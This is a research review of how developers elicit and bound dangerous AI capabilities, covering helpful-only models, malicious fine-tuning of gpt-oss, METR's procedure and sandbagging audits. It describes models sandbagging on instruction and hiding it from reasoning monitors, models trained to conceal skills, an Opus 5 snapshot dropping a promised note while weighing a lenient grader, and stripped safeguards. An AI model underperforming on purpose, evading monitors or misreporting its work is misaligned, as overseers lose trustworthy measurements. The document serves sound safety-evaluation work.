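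Further training may undo the repair. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss several ordinary, rule-following characters. Its scores for scientific knowledge and instruction-following ended close to where they started, which suggests that character training need not reduce capability much. They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the models with characters did so for 60%. By 120 steps, the difference had nearly disappeared. They didn't test helpful-only characters, but a tester who trains a repaired model on a dangerous task should check afterwards that the repair has held.

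### What the side effects do to a capability score

These studies mostly measured behaviour, so the directions below are inferences about what would happen on a test of dangerous skill.

| Side effect | Likely effect on the score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover refusals | Down | A refused question scores zero |
| Sandbagging | Down | The model gets answers wrong on purpose |
| Regret after complying | Neither on single questions, possibly down on long tasks | The model may withdraw a correct answer when asked to review it |
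| Agreement with delusions | Neither on neutral questions, down where the question contains a mistake | The model may accept the mistake it should find |
| Censored answers | Down on the subjects affected | The party line replaces the correct answer |
| Disregard of a system prompt that asks for refusals | Neither, or up if the tester left such a prompt in place | The prompt no longer produces refusals |
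| Broad misalignment | Usually neither, either way on long tasks | The model may give bad advice, or break a rule that stood in its way |

Agreeing with mistakes could affect a model's results on biology tests. Several of the tests OpenAI used for Astra require the model to find errors in laboratory procedures, and a model that tends to accept what it reads would do badly on them.

Most of the effects that change a helpful-only model's score lower it, so a low score is weaker evidence of low capability than it appears. Anthropic partly guards against this by taking the highest score from several versions, because one version may refuse or sandbag where another doesn't. This doesn't help if all the versions underperform on the same questions.

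The Qwen3.5 figures show how a skill can stay hidden after refusals are removed. Suppose a tester had scored the sensitive political questions as a knowledge test and counted only uncensored answers as correct. The unedited model would have scored 6.5% with its refusals marked wrong, 8.2% with them left out and 27.5% with them marked right. The edited model would have scored 3.5%. It might be capable of more, but a tester would have to read its answers to find any sign of that, because a count of refusals would not reveal it.

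A change in tendency can also look like a gain in skill. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, compared two open models with copies that lacked the refusal direction. Each model predicted 5,400 times whether a Polish share would rise or fall over the following week, a task that none of them refused. The edited copy of Google's Gemma 4 predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited copy of Qwen3 did so 7.4 points more often. None of the models showed real skill at the task.

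However, the market rose in 12 weeks and fell in only 6. On the largest companies, the edited Gemma gained an average of 0.57% in the rising weeks and lost an average of 0.61% in the falling ones. Overall it gained about 0.18% a week, while the original roughly broke even. A tester who looked only at profit would have concluded that removing refusals had made the model a better investor.

Fafuła also had to throw out one full set of results. The edited Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled the system prompt, so the two versions had not received the same text. Testers who download an edited model should check its template before they attribute a difference in scores to the missing refusals.

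### A poor guide to the released model's behaviour

The side effects matter more when testers want to know what a model tends to do. Measuring sandbagging only on helpful-only Opus 4.5 would overstate how often the ordinary version sandbags in the same test. For some of the other models, the same approach would understate it. Fafuła found a similar split in the models' stated confidence, which fell slightly in the edited Gemma and rose in the edited Qwen. Because the direction of the change varies by model, testers can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

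Removing refusals can change even harmless behaviour. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something else, ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy as well as answering, but many helpful-only models just answered the question. If a helpful-only model ignores instructions to refuse, testing it also can't show how well a product's system prompt protects its users.

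Testing the released model has a drawback too, because the model may recognise the test. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often avoided sandbagging for this reason, so its good result doesn't establish what it would do in a situation it took to be real.

Helpful-only models also need their own propensity tests if a developer uses them for real work. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* gives the example of training new models to have different values, a job that an ordinary model might resist. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 expressed a wish for fewer restrictions, which would make little difference to a biology quiz but could influence the values of a model it helped to train.

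## Fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task itself

Financial Times reporters stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model will answer dangerous questions, but only as well as its existing skills allow. Someone who has the weights can also improve those skills by training the model on the dangerous task, much as a company would train a model to write better code.

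Testers imitate this with malicious fine-tuning, in which they act as an attacker and train the model to be as capable as possible at a harmful task. Real attackers may not need to train for harm deliberately. Wallace and colleagues point out that training for ordinary science or network defence can also raise dangerous skills.

### The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues ran their study to help OpenAI decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. The attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. OpenAI's researchers played the attacker, using the company's own reinforcement learning tools, which train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

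Few groups have those resources, but one may be enough, because a skilled team can modify a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, makes this point. It divides people who might misuse an open model into four levels, from ordinary users to groups with the resources of a developer.

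The OpenAI researchers began with compliance training, rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The researchers tested this version separately in each experiment, which helps show how much any further training added.

For biology, they then trained the model to browse the web while reasoning and to answer specialist questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added training for that.

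For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and a web browser, but they blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the hardest challenges, written for professionals, out of training to use as a test.

### What the training achieved

The table compares the fine-tuned model with a helpful-only o3 and with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

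| Biology test | Human expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

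The fine-tuned model beat the experts on the threat questions but scored below them on ProtocolQA, despite the extra training on faulty procedures. SecureBio helped run four more biology tests. On these, the model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, so the specialist training seems to have added fairly little. Having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer, known as majority voting, did not raise its scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting.

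The cybersecurity training achieved even less. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, which required chaining several attack steps together. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

Compliance training didn't help gpt-oss with the cybersecurity tasks because the model had never refused them. Browsing didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and giving up too soon.

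The researchers then tried training the model on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and a scaffold in which it proposed several next steps and chose the best. Neither added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how many attempts at each challenge the model would need to solve more of them, using the formula

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt. The exponent α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason, and the lower it is, the less each extra attempt helps. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded software for flaws might be able to make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

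### How well the results support the release

OpenAI published the study on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. Other open models came close to gpt-oss in biology, so releasing it would add little to what attackers could already get. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions.

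The comparison's main weakness is that the rival open models did not get the same training. When those models refused to answer, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts. The closest they came to testing an improved rival was a Perplexity product that apparently combines DeepSeek R1 with browsing. They acknowledge that they underestimated the worst the rival models could do.

Comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that have not been fine-tuned makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50% on a test and a rival scores 47% without fine-tuning. If the same fine-tuning would raise the rival to 52%, gpt-oss adds nothing to what an attacker could get by fine-tuning the rival. The measured lead is already small, so the true lead is probably smaller, which strengthens the case for releasing gpt-oss.

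That argument fails if OpenAI didn't bring out gpt-oss's full capability. The researchers had limited training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they used fairly simple scaffolds. They also didn't try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training text. A better-prepared attacker might therefore have found a larger lead.

The study also can't show how dangerous the rivals already were. If all the models could have reached a dangerous level with training, a small difference between them would not have been reassuring. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach the High or Critical level even if each adds only a little capability.

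### What later open releases have done

Open models have improved a lot since then. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026, scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability. The larger gpt-oss model scored 24.

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access and carried out a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's most dangerous capabilities, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The tests included versions with refusals suppressed, according to NVIDIA's page for the model.

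Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use. This was sensible, because an attacker may prefer a slightly weaker model that is easier to work with. But the open models available for comparison were stronger than those OpenAI had used a year earlier, so a more capable model could pass the same kind of test.

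The developer of GLM-5.3 released it in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through an API, and the weights came last, after the safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions. They also say developers should always run worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning before any frontier open-weight release. They recommend retesting the affected parts if the training data, the tools or the type of release changes materially.

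### Gains from prompting and scaffolding

An attacker who can't afford to train a model may still get more from it with better prompts and tools. But in METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, better scaffolds added only 8 percentage points, far less than OpenAI's post-training did.

METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for such tasks. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which limited its methods. The tasks were also mostly ordinary computer work and question answering. Developers probably spend less effort on dangerous skills, so fine-tuning may improve those more.

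More recent results vary widely. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss gained at most four points, similar to METR's small result, and a scaffold that kept Opus 5 working on ExploitBench also helped only slightly. But on the newer set of browser flaws, relaxing the turn limit and similar restrictions roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The size of the gain probably depends on whether something specific in the set-up limits the model. A tester can't assume an average from other models will apply.

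### METR's procedure for elicitation

METR's guidelines aim to find such obstacles without requiring testers to try every possible improvement. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The team gives the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, adds the best scaffold it has, and picks the strongest version.
2. It runs the model on a development set, a group of practice tasks. It looks for the most important causes of failure, tries to fix them with training or better tools, and repeats the process.
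3. It runs the improved model on a test set, a separate group of tasks that it has not used for tuning.
4. It reads the failed runs and sorts them by how easily more work would fix them. It corrects the easy ones and leaves the rest as failures.
5. It adjusts the score for gains that further work might bring, and reports the result.

The team can stop working on the development set once it has dealt with every spurious failure and every other major cause of failure. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, it can stop after dealing with the five biggest causes.

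Testers use separate tasks for the final score to guard against overfitting, where the fixes work only on the tasks in the development set. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign of overfitting. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and success on a very hard task may be a lucky guess. Testers also have to check whether the model saw the solutions in training.

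METR has a third category between spurious and real failures, called trade-offs, where a fix for one task may make the model worse at another. One example is an agent that checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. The early snapshot of Opus 5 that got stuck checking its protein designs fits this category better than the spurious one. A team can correct such a failure during the test, or try to train the habit away on the development set and then leave any remaining failures uncorrected.

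Under METR's rules, gpt-oss might have scored higher on cybersecurity. METR's list of spurious failures includes giving up with plenty of budget left and not knowing how the tools work, and gpt-oss did similar things. A tester following METR would have fixed these failures or counted the runs as successes. But the habits persisted even though OpenAI had trained the model on similar challenges, so they may be harder to fix than METR's list suggests.

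Sorting the failures therefore takes a lot of judgement. Testers overestimate the model if they wrongly call a failure spurious. METR notes that they underestimate it if a weakness that more work would fix never shows up as a specific failure. For instance, a new technique might improve the model's reasoning on every task.

METR suggests about a month of work, costing less than $2 million. If a developer's own team can't find large improvements in that time, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a major effort. The team could still miss a simple trick, or a later advance could make improvement much easier. METR therefore recommends having another team try to beat the score.

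### How to set a safety margin

The final adjustment needs a scale on which testers can express how much further work might add. In METR's example protocol, tasks fall into levels from 0 to 6 according to how long they take a skilled person. A task at level k takes between 4^k and 4^(k+1) minutes. The tester adds up the model's average success rates at each level to get a total, L, and converts it into hours:

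H = 4^L / 60.

For example, a model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the five lowest levels, and on none at higher levels, has L = 3.34 and H ≈ 1.7 hours.

Suppose the testers expect more elicitation to add m to L. Then

adjusted H = 4^(L + m) / 60 = 4^m × H.

If m is 0.5, the adjusted score is twice the measured one, or about 3.4 hours. If the threshold were 3 hours, the model's measured score would be below it, but its score adjusted for the margin would be above it. The threshold and the value of m are only for illustration.

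METR handles random variation between runs separately from the margin. If a safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, the whole 95% confidence interval must be below it. Otherwise the tester runs the tasks again or treats the model as above the threshold.

The right value of m depends on the developer's plans. A developer that keeps the weights secure and will test again in a few months needs to allow only for improvements in that period. A developer that publishes the weights has to allow for whatever attackers may do with them for years. Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models, which has the same effect as a larger margin. In the example above, halving the threshold to 1.5 hours would lead to the same decision as setting m to 0.5.

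Malicious fine-tuning can replace part of this guess with a measurement. A developer that has tested only a helpful-only version must estimate everything further training might add. After the gpt-oss study, OpenAI still had to allow for better data, better scaffolds and future techniques, but it had measured the results of one serious attempt at training. In its 2024 protocol, METR recommended no general rule for turning adjusted scores into safeguards because it had none it felt able to defend.

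### Drawing out a skill or teaching it

Testers can miss a skill that the model already has if they train it too little, but too much training can teach the model a skill it lacked. In the extreme case, a model trained on the test's own answers could get a perfect score while knowing almost nothing about the subject.

A model's score should include skills newly taught by fine-tuning if attackers can get the weights, but including them will make the score too high if people can use the model only through a chat service. Some of OpenAI's biology data required more expertise than a novice would have, so the results may overstate what a novice could achieve alone.

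The distinction also affects what a developer should conclude about its own model. If the same data would make any open model equally dangerous, withholding one model would achieve little, and restricting access to the data would matter more. If the training works only on the developer's model, the danger comes largely from knowledge already in that model.

A tester can start by measuring the score after each stage of training. For gpt-oss in biology, compliance training and browsing accounted for most of the improvement. Compliance training mainly gives access to knowledge the model already has, while browsing lets the model look up facts it may not have. Testing the compliant model with and without a browser would help separate their effects.

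It also helps to train the model only on harmless tasks in the same format. If it practises using a command line on ordinary programming problems and then does much better on a cyberattack test, it probably already had most of the attack skills and needed practice with the tools. Training on some dangerous subjects and testing on others is less conclusive. Improvement on the untrained subjects can't come from memorised facts, but the model may have learned a new method that works on all of them.

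A large improvement after training on a few examples suggests that the model already had the skill, because a few examples can't teach much. Slow improvement is harder to interpret. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers prompted a model to hide coding skills it was known to have. A short period of training recovered only part of them, and scores were still rising when it ended.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it new material or by drawing out what it already knew. The most direct way to separate the two is to give the same training to a similar model that lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose the model under test improves from 40% to 60%, while the other improves from 25% to 30%. If both learn new material at the same rate, about 5 points of the first model's gain came from new learning and the other 15 from knowledge it already had. But the rates may differ, since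 a model that already knows some biology may learn more of it faster.

A model pre-trained on carefully filtered text could serve as this comparison. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which such models resisted adversarial fine-tuning much better than models whose developers added safeguards after pre-training, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. These models can still use dangerous information supplied through a search tool, so the comparison should run without one. Partial filtering like OpenAI's for gpt-oss would not be enough.

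Testers also need to know whether their training is strong enough to bring out a hidden skill. METR recommends, but does not require, running the whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden skill the testers already know about. If the locked model's final score is lower than the unlocked model's, the procedure has failed to bring out some of the capability. The training should restore the locked model's score while leaving the filtered model's score low. A pass shows only that the procedure can recover a skill hidden in that particular way.

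## What a test can establish about the most a model can do

A test can show that a model is able to write a working software attack, but a failed test shows only that the model didn't write one with the prompt, tools and number of attempts the tester gave it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore describes the company's capability results as a lower bound. But a developer that decides to leave out a safeguard is relying on an upper bound on what the model can do, and failed attempts don't establish one without further argument.

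*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* defines a model as having a capability if it does the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Under this definition, one successful prompt proves that a model has a skill, but to prove that it doesn't, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. The definition also excludes capabilities that only fine-tuning would bring out, which a developer that publishes its model's weights would have to rule out as well.

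Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached one of its capability thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It did so because the model had exceeded most of the test scores that Anthropic had planned to use to rule this out, and on one test the model did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. None of the 16 people Anthropic surveyed thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future scaffolding, though some thought sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools could change that. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but warned that ruling out such thresholds with confidence was becoming harder.

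### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails at a task 60 times in a row. Its chance of success on each attempt, p, could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, 5%.

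A success rate of 5% sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

Even if all 60 attempts fail, an attacker could therefore still be almost certain to succeed. The table shows how many failures it takes to rule this out.

| Failed attempts in the test | 95% upper bound per attempt | Upper bound for an attacker with 50 attempts |
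|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 2,920 | 0.1% | 5% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5%, testers need to see the model fail about 58 times for every attempt the attacker might make. That is feasible for short questions but very expensive for tasks that take a model a day.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a model always succeeds against one target in 20 and never against the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts on one randomly chosen target still has a 5% chance of success. Dependence also weakens the tester's evidence. If testers make six attempts at each of 10 tasks, and the model nearly always fails a given task for the same reason, they have little more than 10 independent observations. Ten failures put an upper bound of 26% on the success rate.

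Extra attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone attacking software can quickly see which attempts failed and discard them, but someone with 50 different laboratory procedures may have no safe or cheap way to find the one that works.

Astra's system card includes one result that allows for retries. Gray Swan, a company that tests the defences of AI systems, tried to hijack models with instructions hidden in material they were reading. Its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. This test measured resistance to attack, not dangerous skill, but a capability test that reports only a single-attempt rate can likewise understate what a model can do with retries.

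These bounds apply only to the set-up that produced the failures. If a better scaffold doubles the model's success rate, the earlier failures can't be used to bound the new rate.

### The highest of several scores

For the biology tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the highest score from several snapshots. This biases the estimate upwards, by an amount that is simple to calculate.

Suppose four snapshots all have a true score of 75%, and each is measured independently with a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the four measurements is on average 1.03 standard errors above the true score, so a developer that reports the highest would report about 80%. If the threshold were 80%, a single measurement would reach it 16% of the time, and the highest of the four would reach it 50% of the time.

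The bias is smaller if the snapshots answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set of questions raises all their scores. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the bias would be about 3.6 points instead of 5. If one snapshot is better than the others, part of its lead is real.

This overestimate can't replace a safety margin, because its size depends on how noisy the test is. With 25 times as many questions, the standard error would fall to 1 point and the overestimate to about the same, but the extra questions would not reveal any skill that the testers had failed to draw out. A developer can remove most of the overestimate by retesting the best snapshot on new questions, then add a margin for what the testing may have missed.

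### When prompting a helpful-only model is enough

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes what a developer would have to show to treat a test result as an upper bound. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a proxy task, elicits the model's best performance on it and extrapolates from that performance to the harm. During the tests, the developer replaces the people and models it is worried about with stand-ins that are at least as dangerous.

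Whether a red team (testers who play the attacker) can establish the most that human attackers could do with a model depends mostly on how its skill and labour compare with theirs. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than the lone terrorists it represents, and it can read the same published research. But it can't represent everything the open-source community might do with a model over several years, so the upper bound it establishes holds only while the model and the methods for using it stay roughly the same. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as methods improve.

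A harder problem is that the model itself may do worse in the test than it would in use. If the developer has only prompted a helpful-only version, its argument rests on three premises:

1. It has listed the ways in which the model might underperform.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of them.
3. The ones that remain are unlikely.

Redwood Research's list of reasons a model may perform below its ability includes sandbagging, an aversion to causing harm, and imitation of humans, where a model answers as a person would instead of as well as it can. Redwood describes the list as incomplete, and developers have already found other behaviour that belongs on it. For example, some helpful-only models give censored answers or accept false statements, and Opus 5 sometimes gets stuck checking its own work. A developer can add problems to the list as they are found, but can't know how many are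 still missing.

Whether helpful-only training stops a model from underperforming depends on how widely the model underperforms. An aversion to harm would probably show up on many dangerous tasks, so including a few of them in the training should remove it. A model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tests might never do so during training, so the training would not correct it. The evidence is not very encouraging even for the easier case of a general aversion to harm. Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged more than the ordinary version.

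Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested the premise on models they knew to be underperforming. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to hide some of their ability, and a blue team tried to identify those two. Of the two, Cedar did badly on many tests by imitating a much smaller model, while Oak did badly only on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles.

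Among other methods, the blue team trained the models to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak did better on the capability tests, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had recovered hidden skills this way, often with training requests much closer to the test questions. Training a model not to refuse can therefore fail to fix other kinds of underperformance. A developer with no model other than a helpful-only one depends heavily on the claim that sandbagging is unlikely.

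### Whether a developer can show that sandbagging is unlikely

Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The model may be unable to work out how to sandbag, its scores may fit the trend from earlier models, or its strengths and weaknesses may look normal, with better results on easy questions than on hard ones. A model that wants to hide a skill also faces a dilemma, because the gap is easier to notice if it underperforms on only a few tasks, but if it underperforms on many, it does badly at work the developer is trying hard to improve, and ordinary training is likely to remove the habit.

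The essay's author did not think the models of the time could do targeted sandbagging. Newer results make it harder to assume that models lack this ability. OpenAI tested Astra on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. When the researchers told Astra to underperform, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI reports the same drop for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the threshold had been 80%, either model could have dropped below it when told to.

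Astra could hide its sandbagging better than Sol could. Another model monitored their written reasoning for sandbagging, and the researchers counted how many cases it caught among the questions that a model normally answered correctly but got wrong when told to sandbag. When they also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of cases for Sol but under 11% for Astra. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's cases. The first stage of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice also read the models' answers and actions, but it caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on WMDP, where a deliberately wrong multiple-choice answer looks much like an accidental one.

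These experiments measured what Astra could do when told to, and they give no evidence that it sandbags on its own initiative. On WMDP, telling Astra that its reasoning was monitored did not by itself lead it to hide anything. But when researchers told it to attack a decoy system in another test, the same kind of notice alone made it write much less reasoning, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

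A model may also need to write down less of its reasoning, and a monitor can't find a plan to underperform in reasoning that the model never writes. UK AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra had a 50% chance of solving competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Looking for a suspicious pattern of scores did not work well in the auditing game either. Cedar was sandbagging, but its scores looked normal because it was imitating a real, weaker model. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' activations, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team classified one of the five models correctly, and was at least 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging.

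One of those harmless models was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had and trusted. To make it look larger, the red team had padded it with layers that did nothing. The blue team therefore expected more from it and read its ordinary failures as suspicious. Probes trained to detect deception did better and gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But they also reacted to harmless habits that the red team had trained into other models, such as overusing double negatives, so the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results.

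The red team had trained Cedar and Oak to fool testers without reasoning about it first. A model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it, or that had to think through when to do it, might be much easier to catch. The game is therefore most relevant to cases where a developer is dishonest or a future model can sandbag without writing out a plan.

Anthropic looks for sandbagging by reviewing transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. It reviewed 1,000 for Opus 4.6 and 850 for Opus 5. The Opus 5 sample included 500 from biology tests on a helpful-only snapshot, 200 from cybersecurity tests on the final model and 150 from AI research tasks on a near-final version. A model graded each Opus 5 transcript on a ten-point scale for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness, and only 18 scored above the lowest level. In 16 of these, Opus 5 had found a way to get a higher score but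 decided that using it would be cheating or would miss the point of the task. The other two were about designing DNA that gets past safety screening. In those, Opus 5 either left out some limitations it had considered or gave a different answer from the one it had described. Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

The grader found no sandbagging in the 500 biology transcripts, but how reassuring that is depends on what share of cases it would catch. If it catches all of them, the 95% upper bound on the rate of sandbagging is 0.6%. If it catches only 11%, the bound rises to 5.4%. The 11% comes from a different company's model that was instructed to hide its sandbagging, so it may not apply to Opus 5. Anthropic could measure the share for Opus 5 by telling it to sandbag in some of the same tests and counting how many of those transcripts the grader flags.

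In an example from Anthropic, an early snapshot of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two charges overlapped. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap, then left out the note. At that point, a tool that translates the model's internal activations into short descriptions produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the model's visible text had mentioned a grader. The descriptions may not be accurate, and this wasn't sandbagging, but someone reading only the transcript would have had no reason to suspect that the model was considering how its work would be graded.

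### When fine-tuning on the task is enough

A developer that can't show that sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is unlikely can try to train it away. It fine-tunes the model on some examples of the dangerous task and then tests it on others. Redwood Research breaks the argument for this method into three claims: a model that would underperform on the test also underperforms on the training examples, underperforming in training leads to a worse result there, and the training then stops the model from underperforming.

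The claim about the training examples is easiest to support when the developer has many similar tasks and divides them at random between training and testing. But there may be only a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, randomly assigns five to training and five to testing, and the model sandbags on exactly one. There is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. Developers may also make the training and test tasks different on purpose, so that training brings out skills without teaching them, but this makes it easier for a model to underperform only on the test.

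Early evidence on this point was encouraging. In 2024 experiments with password-locked models, fine-tuning on one easily recognised group of problems also restored performance on other groups, and sometimes unlocked skills that the researchers had hidden with a different password.

The auditing game gave a more mixed result. Training Cedar on one correct answer to a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points. Training Oak on other kinds of task didn't raise its score on the puzzles, the only test on which it was holding back. A developer therefore can't rely on training with safer tasks to reveal a skill that the model hides only on the dangerous task.

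Training can penalise underperformance only if someone can demonstrate good work or at least recognise it. In the 2024 experiments, good demonstrations brought the models close to their full ability on most tasks. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, brought them above Llama 7B's level but not to their full ability, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Without good demonstrations, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the hidden performance, provided the researchers could recognise good answers and the weak demonstrations weren't too poor.

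The most capable models may have no better model or human expert to copy. Redwood Research notes that people can partly make up for this by spending a week on an example that a model produces in five minutes. But a model's best strategy may differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. Training such an agent to work like a person could make it perform worse, and the developer would then underestimate what it can do.

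There is fairly strong evidence that penalising sandbagging in training removes it. An instruction not to sandbag is simple, so a model should need few examples to learn it. In the 2024 experiments, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. In the auditing game, one correct demonstration from the same test restored both Cedar and Oak to full performance.

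This only partly helped the blue team. It had 80 more person-hours for training and correctly identified Cedar, but ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking puzzles. It now had two of the five models right. Later analysis found that training on a single demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 points, although Oak had been hiding only 13 points. Harmless models sometimes improved after training too, one of them by 10 points on hard science questions. A large gain after training is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging.

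A developer that wants an upper bound on what a model can do can train every model on the task and use the higher of the scores before and after training. It doesn't need to know whether a gain comes from undoing deliberate underperformance, from ordinary practice or from learning something new. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for the near future.

Training could still fail in several ways:

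- A model might sandbag so rarely that stopping would hardly change its average result in training. This matters if a single success on any of a thousand tasks would be dangerous.
- Some future models might learn on the job over weeks in a way that no training run had directly taught them. Developers might then be unable to bring this ability out with training either.
- A model might recognise text that it didn't write, copy good demonstrations during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers.
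- Under reinforcement learning, a model might avoid ever trying the best approach, so the training would never reward it.

Redwood Research thinks the last of these is fairly easy to counter when people can suggest an approach and check that the model follows it. It also doubts that current models could deliberately interfere with training in more sophisticated ways.

Stress tests on password-locked models are the best direct evidence that a training procedure works, but training might work less well on a model that began to underperform on its own. These tests can also check only whether training recovers skills that researchers already know how to reveal. Cedar and Oak both came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, so one of the most encouraging results comes from a narrow set of examples.

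### From a test to a real project

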